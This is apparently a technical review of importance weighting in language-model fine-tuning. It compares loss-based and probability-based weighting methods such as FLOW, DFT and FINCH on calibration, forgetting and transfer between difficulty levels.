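Importance weights regain their effect if training adjusts only a small part of a large network. In last-layer retraining, a developer retrains only the final layer on a small new data set. The layer often has too few useful parameters to fit all the new examples.

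Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out the best weight for a rare class in this setting, defined as the one that minimizes the error on whichever class does worse. The usual choice is the ratio of common to rare examples. They show that the best weight is larger when data are limited:

ρ = R + (R − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

Here R is the usual ratio, π is the rare class's share of the data, and δ is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. If 20% of examples are in the rare class, R is 4. With one parameter for every five examples, δ is 0.2 and the best weight is 7. The formula assumes squared loss and a bell-shaped distribution for each class.

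The table shows the error rates that the paper's equations give at each weight for this example, where the centers of the two classes are four standard deviations apart.

| Weight on the rare class | Error on the rare class | Error on the common class | Error overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 5.65% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

The weight changes which examples the model gets right. Most of the gain for the rare class comes from the usual ratio of 4, and the corrected weight of 7 adds little here. Each increase in the weight also raises the overall error, which is worthwhile if errors on the rare class are worse than other errors. If rarity is a poor proxy for value, the weight of 7 has raised the number of errors by about 70% for no benefit.

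Discarding common examples until the classes are equal in size does much worse than weighting. It leaves 40% of the data, and the same equations give an error of 9.1% on both classes. Byrd and Lipton found the opposite in their networks, where removing examples worked and weighting did not. A network that fits all its training examples responds to which examples are present, whereas a small layer responds to their weights and does worse with less data.

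When δ exceeds 2π, no finite weight makes the two error rates equal, and the rare class always has the higher error rate. When the rare class makes up 10% of the examples, this happens if there are fewer than five examples per parameter.

Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on a ResNet34, an image classifier, retraining its last layer ten times at each sample size. They used two tasks: recognizing straight hair in celebrity photographs, 21% of which showed it, and telling planes from trucks in a set with 9% planes. Nearly all the variation in the last layer's inputs lay in three dimensions for the hair task and two for the plane task, so they used those numbers in the formula. With 20 examples, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 instead of 3.8 for hair and about 21 instead of 10 for planes. In both tasks, the larger weight improved accuracy on the class the model got right less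 often. The results for planes were noisy because a sample of 20 contained only one or two of them. The formula's weight was close to the best weight for planes but only roughly matched it for hair.

### Where fine-tuning of language models falls

Supervised fine-tuning usually stops after a few epochs, long before the effect of the weights faded in the BERT test. A large model could in principle memorize a small training set, but only with very low loss on every token. A model that gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of 0.99 gives the whole response a probability of only 13%. Training error, as Zhai and colleagues use the term, is therefore well above zero when most runs end, so their result does not apply to those runs.

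Proxy weights should usually have a real effect in fine-tuning, but this is an inference from the theory and from tests on other kinds of model. The closest direct evidence is the BERT test, which used a small classifier, class weights and an optimizer that few people now use for fine-tuning. Chatterjee and colleagues found that changing the weight on prompt tokens altered the benchmark scores of fine-tuned language models. But none of these experiments used a proxy for value to set the weights.

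The theory also suggests that a wrong proxy does the most harm where the model is still improving, and where improving on one kind of example makes it worse on another. In a short run, each example moves the parameters by an amount roughly proportional to its weight, so the proxy determines how a limited amount of training is divided among the examples. Examples the model already answers with near certainty have small gradients, so their weights make little difference.

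The size of the training set matters too. If a tenth of the examples have ten times the weight of the others, a set of 52,000 prompt-response pairs has an effective size of about 17,000, which is still large. A set of 1,000 has an effective size of 331, and the 100 examples that the proxy favors carry just over half of the total weight. Pretraining makes up for some of this shortage because the model starts with most of the relevant knowledge. The formula for effective sample size does not account for this.

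## What happens when the weights come from the model's own losses?

A developer can compute importance weights from the loss that a model gives each example or token, using either a frozen copy from before fine-tuning or the model in training. Focal loss works this way and, like a difficulty weight, gives more weight to text the model predicts badly. Many recent methods for fine-tuning language models instead give more weight to text the model already predicts well. Their designers want to limit forgetting of abilities the model had before fine-tuning, or to improve results on new problems.

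Ordinary fine-tuning also changes calibration, so a fair test compares the weighted model with an unweighted one fine-tuned on the same data for the same time, rather than with the original model.

### Calibration after ordinary fine-tuning

Base models, which have had only pretraining, are often well calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, but instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, were not.

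To explain this, they extend the result of Błasiok and colleagues from single predictions to the meaning of whole answers. The argument covers text like the pretraining data but gives no guarantee for a model later fine-tuned on a small data set of a different kind.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a four-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Instruction tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 points, but it also raised the expected calibration error of the answer probabilities from 0.06 to 0.19. Using the models' chat format raised the error further, to 0.22. For Qwen3-4B, a small model also used in a test of weighting methods below, instruction tuning raised the error from 0.04 to 0.24.

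Instruction tuning usually combines SFT with reinforcement learning, so these figures do not isolate the effect of SFT. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, applied SFT alone to several open models, using one instruction data set, and found that it worsened calibration on MMLU. They point to a theorem in which the upper bound on calibration error for new kinds of data rises as a model's internal features become more alike. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning has this effect on features.

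The evidence is less clear for open-ended tasks. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests six models and 12 confidence measures on translation from English to Afrikaans, question answering and maths word problems. It uses "calibration" to mean how well confidence ranks a model's outputs by quality, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one, so a model can score 1 and still be overconfident in every output. Calibration got worse after SFT in 112 of the 216 combinations of task, model and measure, and better in 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the combinations that got worse and 47 of those that got better.

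The near-even split probably reflects the scoring more than the models. The change for average token probability was almost equal and opposite to the change for average token entropy in all 18 pairs of model and task. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. For Gemma 2 2B on question answering, the two changes were +0.574 and −0.579. High entropy means low confidence, so this pattern would appear if the scoring treated high entropy as high confidence. The ranking improved in 13 of the 18 pairs when judged by average token probability alone, and four of the five declines were on maths.

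The length of training also matters. The ranking score could drop by up to 0.29 from one epoch to the next. Changing the number of training examples between 100 and 2,000 made a significant difference in 31 of the 216 combinations, and in 13 when every run had the same number of steps. Average token probability tended to rise with each epoch whether or not the answers got better. On question answering, 36% to 47% of outputs gained confidence from one epoch to the next without improving, while 4% to 19% gained confidence and improved. A weighted run that stops at a different epoch from its unweighted control could therefore differ in calibration for that reason alone.

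### Weights that favor what the model already expects

Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, proposed a method called FLOW. Before fine-tuning starts, it computes each example's loss ℓ under the original model and gives the example a fixed weight

w = exp(−ℓ / τ)

where τ is the median of those losses. An example with a loss of zero gets a weight of 1, one at the median gets 0.37, and one at four times the median gets 0.02. The formula is the solution to a small optimization problem, which rewards putting weight on low-loss examples and penalizes concentrating it on a few of them. Distributionally robust optimization, a family of methods that protect against the worst case, leads to the same formula with a plus sign, and so gives the hardest examples the most weight.

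Other methods weight individual tokens. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) multiplies each token's loss by p, the probability that the model in training currently gives that token. The training algorithm treats this weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. TALR raises the probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is now a number the developer chooses, and sets a minimum weight. With τ = 2, a token with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.01 under DFT.

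EAFT weights each token by the entropy of the model's predictions rather than the probability of the correct token. The weight is the entropy of the K most likely tokens divided by log K, so it is 1 when all K are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain of one.

*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) kept DFT's formula but took the probability from a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. One variant selects tokens by cumulative probability instead, because plain probabilities put too much weight on easy tokens.

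*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPFT, which weights each token of a worked maths solution by the probability a frozen copy of the model assigns it when given the correct final answer. By Bayes' rule, this weight equals the token's ordinary probability times the factor by which the token raises the frozen model's probability for the correct answer. A token with an ordinary probability of 0.2 that doubles the probability of the correct answer gets a weight of 0.4. The model being trained is not given the answer in its prompt.

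| Method | Weight | Model that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| FLOW | exp(−loss / median loss), one per example | Frozen original |
| DFT | Probability of the token | Model in training |
| TALR | Probability to the power 1/τ, with a minimum | Model in training |
| EAFT | Entropy of the K likeliest tokens / log K | Model in training |
| PriFT | Probability of the token | Frozen original |
| SPFT | Probability of the token, given the correct answer | Frozen original |

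FLOW's weight is also a probability raised to a power, because a loss is the negative logarithm of a probability. For a one-token answer, exp(−ℓ/τ) equals p^(1/τ), which is TALR's formula applied to the frozen model. So the weights depend on the answer in every method in the table except EAFT.

### Frozen weights and moving weights

When the weight is a frozen model's probability, the formula for answer-dependent weights becomes

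learned probability ∝ share of the data × frozen model's probability

Suppose that in contexts the model cannot tell apart, the data continue with token A 60% of the time and token B 40%. If the frozen model gave both tokens the same probability, the weights are equal and cancel, so the new model learns 0.6 for A. If the frozen model gave A 0.1 and B 0.9, the new model learns (0.6 × 0.1)/(0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9), or about 0.14, for A, and adding more examples does not correct the error.

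With DFT, the weight changes as the model learns. Hu and colleagues analyze an idealized version in which training reaches the best model for the current weights, recomputes the weights from that model, and repeats. Each round multiplies the model's probabilities by the data's shares again, so after k rounds

probability after k rounds ∝ starting probability × (share of the data)^k

The odds of A against B grow by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in every round. The table shows how the probability of A changes from two starting points, and includes TALR with τ = 2 and frozen weights for comparison.

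| Rounds | DFT, starting at 0.5 | DFT, starting at 0.1 | TALR, starting at 0.5 | Frozen weights, starting at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.14 |

Hu and colleagues prove that DFT eventually gives all the probability to the most common token in the data, provided the model initially gives that token some probability. A model that assigns a probability of 0.98 to something that happens 60% of the time is badly overconfident, and further DFT training makes it worse.

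Real training updates the weights at every small step and never reaches the best model between updates, but DFT still has the same endpoint. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so multiplying it by p leaves the gradient of p. DFT therefore increases the average probability of the correct token, whereas ordinary training increases the average of its logarithm. If the model gives A a probability of q, the average probability of the correct token is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which equals 0.4 + 0.2q and is highest at q = 1. DFT thus replaces log loss with a loss of 1 − p, which is not a proper loss.

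With τ above 1, TALR stops at an intermediate point, where its probabilities are proportional to the data's shares raised to the power τ/(τ − 1). For τ = 2 the power is 2, so A's probability ends at 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. As τ grows, the power approaches 1, and both the distortion and the weighting disappear.

EAFT's weights also change during training, but they need not sharpen the model's predictions. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, point out that entropy depends on the model's whole prediction, not on which token comes next in the data. Tokens A and B therefore get the same weight in the same context, and the weight cancels out of their ratio. EAFT does change how much each context counts, which matters when a model has to compromise between contexts. It gives more weight to places where many words would fit, including filler such as "umm".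 When Yu and colleagues inserted noise into text, the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy weights contained 55% of the noise.

RankTuner weights each token by comparing the correct token's rank in the model's predictions with the rank expected if those predictions were right. The weight lies between 0.5 and 2 and is largest for tokens the model confidently got wrong. In the example, B ranks second and gets 1.29 times the weight of A, so the learned probability of A is 0.54 instead of 0.60. This is a mild shift toward underconfidence, as with focal loss.

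### Signs of sharpening in trained models

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 10,000 maths problems for one epoch and tracked their predictions during training. Under DFT, the probability of the top-ranked token rose quickly, entropy fell sharply, and the model moved further from the original than under any other method they tracked. Ordinary SFT kept the predictions relatively spread out. SPFT fell between the two, but its distance from the original model was closer to SFT's.

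These are changes in confidence, not calibration, because a model that has learned more should be more confident. Sampling several solutions per problem gives a better clue to calibration. Hu and colleagues sampled eight and recorded the average share of correct solutions and the share of problems with at least one correct solution. The table gives both, averaged over five maths benchmarks.

| Model | SFT | DFT | PriFT | SPFT |
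|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 26.0 / 50.6 | 29.6 / 46.4 | 27.8 / 54.8 | 32.9 / 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 33.9 / 57.5 | 35.9 / 49.8 | 38.7 / 59.8 | 42.7 / 64.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 23.9 / 48.6 | 25.0 / 44.0 | 25.8 / 48.6 | 25.9 / 49.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36.4 / 56.3 | 42.1 / 58.5 | 48.6 / 66.0 | 47.8 / 64.9 |

DFT raised the average score of all four models but lowered the best-of-eight score of three. For the 7B model, a single solution was right about 2 points more often than after SFT, but eight attempts solved nearly 8 points fewer problems, probably because the eight solutions had become more alike. Both scores rose for the largest model, but extra attempts still added less than after SFT. PriFT and SPFT, which use frozen weights, raised the average score and matched or beat SFT on the best of eight.

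Hu and colleagues also compared frozen and moving weights within SPFT on the 1.5B model. Frozen weights gave a better average score, 32.9 against 29.8, but almost the same best-of-eight score, 55.7 against 54.9. On one of the five benchmarks, the university-level science problems of Minerva Math, the model trained with moving weights scored 10.7 points higher when given eight attempts. Freezing the weights helps overall, but the evidence is weaker than the theory might suggest.

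Wang and colleagues examined how the weights change during training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with DFT on 10,000 medical exam questions and compared its token probabilities with those of the original model on 64 held-out examples. The correlation between the two fell to about 0.8 early in training and stayed there, and the average gap reached about 0.18. They also sorted the tokens into five groups by the probability the original model gave them. DFT pushed probabilities toward 1 in the groups that started high and toward 0 in the lowest. SFT produced the same pattern more weakly.

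This seems to conflict with the proof by Hu and colleagues, in which the model ends up favoring the most common token in the data whatever its starting point. The results differ because the proof assumes an idealized version of training in which every round runs to completion. Under log loss, the pull on the correct token's raw score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, and DFT multiplies this pull by p. If p is 0.001, the pull under DFT is a thousandth as strong as under ordinary training. That is enough given enough time, but in a short run the score hardly moves, and the model keeps the preferences it started with.

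A frozen model gives good weights only if it is the original model. Wang and colleagues froze copies of the model at several points during fine-tuning and used each to weight the training of a fresh model. A copy trained on just 2,000 examples gave clearly worse results than the original, and copies with enough training did worse than weights that were updated throughout training.

Under the same weighting rule, weights from the frozen original model always gave better results than weights from the model in training, but the choice of rule also mattered. Average accuracy on three medical tests was 33.4% after ordinary SFT and 35.8% with tokens weighted by the original model's probabilities. Training only on the half of the tokens to which the original model assigned the highest probabilities gave 30.6%, and training only on the less likely half gave 35.7%. The gain from probability weighting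 therefore does not show that easy, high-probability tokens are the useful ones, since the less likely half alone did about as well as the full set with probability weights.

### What FLOW preserves and what it costs

FLOW is meant to preserve what the model could do before fine-tuning. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on 395,000 maths problems with worked answers, and ResNet-50, an image classifier, on six new sets of images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

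| Test | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | FLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: grade-school maths (new task) | 24.5 | 63.4 | 62.6 |
| Gemma: common sense | 57.2 | 55.1 | 57.6 |
| Gemma: MMLU | 49.6 | 45.6 | 49.3 |
| Gemma: short programs | 28.4 | 16.8 | 26.8 |
| ResNet-50: six new image sets | n/a | 91.8 | 86.3 |
| ResNet-50: ImageNet (original task) | 79.0 | 36.9 | 76.1 |

With Gemma, FLOW kept nearly all the old abilities and lost less than one point on the new task. With Llama 3.2 3B, it lost 1.4 points on maths but still scored 36.0% on short programs, compared with 17.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. With ResNet-50, it lost 5.5 points on the new image sets and gained 39 points on the old task. The ImageNet scores also depend on a favorable procedure, since Sanyal and colleagues restored the original model's final layer and normalization layers before testing.

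Sanyal and colleagues analyze why this works in a linear model whose old and new tasks have different solutions. The weights shrink the gradient along the direction that separates the two solutions, so training moves slowly along it. Weighted and unweighted training would both eventually reach the new task's solution, as happens with any fixed weights when a model can fit all its data. In that setting, FLOW therefore protects the old task only by slowing the move to the new solution.

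These figures all measure accuracy, which can stay the same while the model's probabilities change. How much the weighting hurts performance on the new task also depends on what the easy examples teach. Gemma already solved a quarter of the grade-school problems, so the examples it found easy probably helped it learn to solve the rest. A model learning facts it has never seen has no such examples.

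### Learning new facts

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods on such a task and measured calibration as well. They also propose an alternative, FINCH, which leaves every weight at 1 and changes the learning rate, the size of each training step.

FINCH rests on a limit to how much one step can harm old abilities. The proof has three parts. The rise in loss on old tasks cannot exceed the largest change in the log-probability of any old answer. That change is at most roughly the learning rate times the size of the gradient, up to a constant. The size of the gradient is in turn at most a constant times the square root of the current loss. Multiplying these together gives

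harm from one step ≤ constant × learning rate × √(current loss)

plus a smaller term. FINCH therefore divides the learning rate by the square root of a running average of the loss, up to a fixed maximum. When the loss is 4, it takes steps half as large as when the loss is 1, and when the loss is 0.25 it takes steps twice as large.

This resembles a model-dependent weight, since a batch with a high loss has less influence. But every token in a batch shares the same factor, so the weighting barely favors one answer over another, and the best model under FINCH is the same as under ordinary training. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, which rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradients. Prashant and colleagues say the proven limit on harm may also be far from the actual harm, so the case for FINCH depends on its experimental results.

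The instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, which no model could have known about beforehand. To test learning, the model answered 400 reworded multiple-choice questions about the same authors. To test calibration, it answered TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and stated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The last three columns of the table show changes in points from the model before fine-tuning, and a higher Brier score is worse. STM drops tokens with a loss above 2.5, which corresponds to a probability below about 0.08. "General benchmarks" averages four tests of common sense, knowledge and instruction-following.

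| Method | Accuracy on new facts | General benchmarks | TruthfulQA accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| FLOW | 77.5 | −8.0 | −11.7 | +12.8 |
| TALR | 62.5 | −2.5 | −5.4 | +12.7 |
| DFT | 55.8 | −1.1 | −4.9 | +6.7 |
| STM | 53.8 | +0.6 | −0.7 | +1.9 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | −2.6 | +9.1 |

STM and DFT look good in the table's last column because they taught the model almost nothing and so did little damage. The model trained with DFT answered nine more of the 400 questions correctly than the untrained model, and the one trained with STM answered one more. Both methods shrink or remove the influence of tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and the invented names and dates are such tokens. When Prashant and colleagues raised STM's threshold so that the model learned more, it forgot roughly as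 much as it did with SFT.

The methods rank differently when the rise in Brier score is measured per point gained on the new facts. SFT gained 30 points, and its Brier score rose by 0.49 points for each one. The rise per point was 0.53 for FLOW, 1.4 for TALR and 0.31 for FINCH. FLOW learned the most of the weighting methods but was no better than SFT by this measure. It also forgot nearly as much as SFT here, and it forgot more on Llama-3-8B, where it lost 12.2 points on the general benchmarks and SFT lost 9.0.

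This result matters for developers who weight examples by value. They often fine-tune a model to teach it new facts, but weights that rise with the model's own probability reduce the influence of those facts. Such weighting equates high loss with low value, even when the loss is high because the fact is new and worth learning.

### What the Brier scores measure

A model's Brier score can rise just because it gets more answers wrong. If a model always states 100% confidence, its Brier score equals its error rate, so each point of accuracy it loses adds one point. After SFT, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 13.9 points and the Brier score rose by 14.7, about as much as it would for such a model. After FINCH, accuracy fell by only 2.6 points but the score rose by 9.1, and after TALR, accuracy fell by 5.4 points and the score rose by 12.7. Most of the rise for FINCH and TALR therefore probably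 comes from less accurate confidence, while SFT's could come almost entirely from forgetting.

A real model can have a calibration error close to that of a model that always states 100%. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B for its percentage confidence in each of the four options of MMLU questions, the calibration error was 0.65. Stating 100% for every option would give an error of 0.75, because one option in four is right. The researchers also found that models state more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. For Qwen3-4B, the difference was about 20 points. In the test by Prashant and colleagues, the model gave its answer and confidence together, so this tendency may have raised every score in the table, including the starting one.

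Stated confidence is also a poor test of sharpening. DFT sharpens token probabilities in contexts like the training data, but the Brier scores come from the confidence the model stated in its answers to unrelated questions. DFT could therefore have severely sharpened probabilities on the questions about authors despite its small increase in Brier score on TruthfulQA, and a large increase would not have proved sharpening. A direct test would compare each method's token probabilities with observed frequencies on held-out questions from the training task.

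### Two other tasks

Prashant and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same model on undergraduate chemistry questions and on following instructions in Galician, a language spoken in northwestern Spain. The Galician score is how often a judge model rated the fine-tuned model's Galician at least as good as the original's, adjusted for ties so that the original scores 50%.

| Method | Chemistry accuracy | Chemistry, Brier change | Galician score | Galician, Brier change |
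|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.2 | 0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| SFT | 62.5 | +1.4 | 89.0 | +6.2 |
| FLOW | 58.3 | −1.1 | 90.0 | +6.2 |
| TALR | 48.3 | +2.2 | 77.5 | +3.7 |
| DFT | 46.7 | +6.5 | 80.0 | +1.6 |
| STM | 49.2 | +0.1 | 81.5 | +12.3 |
| FINCH | 65.0 | +2.6 | 90.0 | +3.3 |

The ranking of the methods changes from task to task. STM had the smallest rise in Brier score on new facts and by far the largest on Galician. DFT had the largest rise on chemistry and the smallest on Galician. FLOW's Galician figure is suspect because its results on all three reliability tests exactly match SFT's, even though the two methods' Galician scores differ. The match may be a copying error.

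Chemistry is the best task for judging the weighted methods, since all of them learned a good deal there. DFT gained about half as much accuracy as SFT, yet its Brier score rose more than four times as much. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA also rose by 2.2 points, so forgetting cannot explain the higher Brier score. The model's stated confidence must have become less accurate, as the sharpening theory would suggest. SFT lost 5.9 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA, but its Brier score rose by only 1.4, which means its confidence partly adjusted to its errors.

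FLOW had the best calibration in chemistry. Its Brier score was 1.1 points lower than before fine-tuning, but its accuracy on the new task was 4.2 points below SFT's. No other method improved on the original model's Brier score on any of the three tasks. However, TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so a change of one or two points could easily be chance.

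## Does extra weight on hard examples improve a model on other tasks?

FLOW and similar methods favor text that a model already predicts well. Difficulty weights instead favor hard examples, and developers who use them hope that what the model learns from those examples will also help it on other tasks. Most of the evidence comes from models trained only on hard examples, which is equivalent to giving all other examples a weight of zero. A more moderate weighting would probably have smaller effects.

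### Arguments for and against

Hard examples have larger gradients. The gradient of log loss with respect to the correct answer's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct answer, so easy examples add little once the model has learned them. *DRIVE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to justify a method for weighting fine-tuning data. One special case gives each example a weight of exp(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the current model's loss on that example. This is FLOW's formula with the sign of the exponent reversed. By default, the full method starts by favoring examples that were easy for the original model and gradually shifts toward those that are hard for the current model.

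Hard tasks may also use the skills that easy ones require. An eight-step word problem uses the same arithmetic as a two-step problem, so a model that learns to solve the first might not need training on the second.

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, describe two ways that favoring hard examples fails. Some examples have a high loss because their labels are wrong or ambiguous. Others are outliers, with unusual features that rarely come up when people use the model. A model can also fail to learn anything general from an example that is too far beyond its abilities.

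### Training on one level of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues directly tested transfer between levels of difficulty. They used six sets of questions, each ranked by how often models failed them, and divided each set into ten equal bins. The sets cover school science, grade-school maths, competition maths, expert-level multiple choice, a mix of tasks chosen to be hard for language models, and reasoning about long stories. The largest set has about 1,200 questions per bin and the smallest about 76.

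They fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each run used a single bin for five epochs. They then measured accuracy on the other nine bins and subtracted the same model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

The gains were largest in bins next to the training bin and shrank with distance, sometimes until the model did worse than before fine-tuning. On the expert-level questions, a model trained on the easiest bin improved on other easy bins, but the gain faded quickly from the middle of the range upward. On the mixed hard tasks, training on the hardest bins made models worse at the easy questions. On school science, performance barely changed in any bin. On grade-school maths, transfer was moderate for the Qwen models and absent in most bins for the Llama models. Neither easy nor hard training data gave consistent gains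 across the range, and larger models showed the same pattern as smaller ones.

The small bins may explain part of this. Kordi and colleagues left out two other data sets with fewer than 55 questions per bin because the models showed no sign of learning from them. The school science bins have only 117 questions, so the flat result there may also reflect too little training data. The experiment did not include mixtures of bins, so it shows that training on a narrow range of difficulty transfers poorly, but not how much of each level to include.

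### Earlier work on easy data

In 2024, the evidence seemed to favor easy examples. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared models given easy examples, hard examples or none, and tested them all on hard questions. They measured the share of the gain that easy data recovered:

share recovered = (score with easy data − score with no data) / (score with hard data − score with no data)

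Easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gain on science, general knowledge and maths questions. Hase and colleagues think these examples draw out knowledge the model already has from pretraining, and do not claim that the examples teach new skills. The effect weakened when the gap in difficulty was very large. A few eighth-grade science questions in the prompt recovered 74% of the gain on college questions, while third-grade questions recovered 57%.

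Both findings can be true, because the two studies measured different things. If training on hard questions raised accuracy on hard questions by 2 points and training on easy ones raised it by 1.6, the easy data would recover 80% of the gain. But Kordi and colleagues, who compared against the untrained model, would see almost no improvement from either.

Kordi and colleagues suggest other reasons for the disagreement. Earlier studies mostly used human measures of difficulty, which are poor guides to what is hard for models, and divided the questions into only two or three levels. The use of human measures cannot be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also tried a measure based on models' losses and got similar results. Hase and colleagues also used only 160 examples when training parameters, and at most ten when they put examples in the prompt, which changes no parameters.

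A second 2024 study, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, came closer to the later result. It fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter maths model on easy problems, hard problems or both. Training on both gave the best accuracy over the full test set, but lower accuracy on the hard test questions than training on either kind alone.

### Hard data needs more examples

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trace much of the disagreement to the size of the training set. They first split three data sets into thirds by the length of the worked solution, and fine-tuned a small maths model on each third of each set. The first two rows of the table show accuracy on a maths benchmark, and the third shows accuracy on MMLU.

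| Training data | Shortest solutions | Medium | Longest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math | 61.1 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| OpenMath | 71.7 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| OpenScience | 53.4 | 53.0 | 41.2 |

No difficulty level was best everywhere. The last row is the closest test here of transfer to other tasks, because MMLU covers many subjects besides science. Training on the hardest third gave far worse results there than training on the others. Liu and colleagues then varied both difficulty and training set size on OpenMath, from 1,000 to 128,000 examples. At each size, an intermediate difficulty worked best, and the best difficulty rose as the training set grew.

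Their explanation has two parts. If the training data are much easier than the test, the model has to extrapolate. If the data are very hard, fitting them requires large changes to the model, and a small sample does not pin those changes down. A bound from learning theory puts the gap between test loss and training loss at roughly

√(change to the model / number of examples) + mismatch between training and test data

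More examples shrink the first term but not the second, so harder data become worthwhile as the set grows. Liu and colleagues explain their results by assuming that harder data require a larger change, but the bound does not imply this.

One experiment tested the idea on artificial word problems whose difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations. The starting model had been trained on problems with two to eight operations. Fine-tuning on relatively easy problems improved its results on easy tests and worsened them on hard ones. With a limited training set, fine-tuning on very hard problems worsened results at every difficulty level. The training loss converged in all cases, so the model fitted the hard examples without learning a general method from them, and it lost some of its earlier ability.

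Raising the weight on the hardest tenth of a data set shifts training toward harder material, which needs more examples, but it also lowers the effective sample size. DFT, which instead favors tokens the model already finds likely, beat ordinary fine-tuning in the same tests when there were too few examples for the difficulty of the data, and fell behind once there were enough.

Two studies of other training methods also found benefits from mixed or easier data. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), small models learned from a larger model's feedback on their own answers, and those that practised on only very easy or very hard maths generally did worse than those that practised on a mixture. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) used reinforcement learning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 44.6% on competition problems after training on grade-school problems and about 39% after training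 on competition problems, but a model a third of that size did better after training on competition problems.

### Why a wrong label looks hard

A model that has learned the general pattern gives a wrong label a low probability, so the example has a high loss. *LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for classifiers, assuming that examples of each class keep their true label more often than they receive any one wrong label. Among examples with the same recorded label, the best possible network then always has a lower loss on the correctly labeled ones. For example, if there are five classes, 60% of labels are right, and the errors are spread evenly over the other four classes, the best network gives a correct label a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.1, so the losses are 0.51 and 2.30.

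A weight based on loss is therefore answer-dependent, and it favors the wrong answer. Suppose 95% of the labels on similar questions are right and 5% give the same wrong answer, and a model has learned these shares exactly. If we weight each label by exp(loss) under that model, its weight is one divided by its share. In the formula for answer-dependent weights, share times weight is then 1 for both answers, so a new model trained with these weights learns to give each a probability of 50%.

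The effect is also severe when the errors are scattered. Suppose 50 of 1,000 examples have wrong labels, and the model gives those labels a probability of 0.02. It gives 50 difficult but correct labels 0.3 and the other 900 labels 0.9. An example's share of the total pull on the model is its weight times 1 − p, divided by the sum of that product over all examples, where p is the probability the model gives the example's label.

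| Examples | Number | Loss | Weight, exp(loss) | Share of pull, no weights | Share of pull, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 50 | 3.91 | 50 | 28% | 92% |
| Hard, correct label | 50 | 1.20 | 3.3 | 20% | 4% |
| Easy, correct label | 900 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 52% | 4% |

All the wrong labels, which are 5% of the data, fall in the highest-loss tenth, where they make up half the examples but get 94% of the weight. Even without weights, their influence is more than five times their share of the data, and the weights leave almost no influence for the hard, correctly labeled examples they were meant to emphasize.

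### Choosing examples that are learnable as well as hard

Mindermann and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2022. They train a small reference model on separate data, then score each candidate example by

score = loss under the model in training − loss under the reference model

and train on the tenth of each large batch with the highest scores. The reference model has never seen the example, so it cannot predict a wrong label either, and the two high losses nearly cancel. For instance, a mislabeled example with losses of 3.9 and 3.7 scores 0.2, while a hard but learnable one with losses of 1.2 and 0.3 scores 0.9. An example the model has already learned scores about zero.

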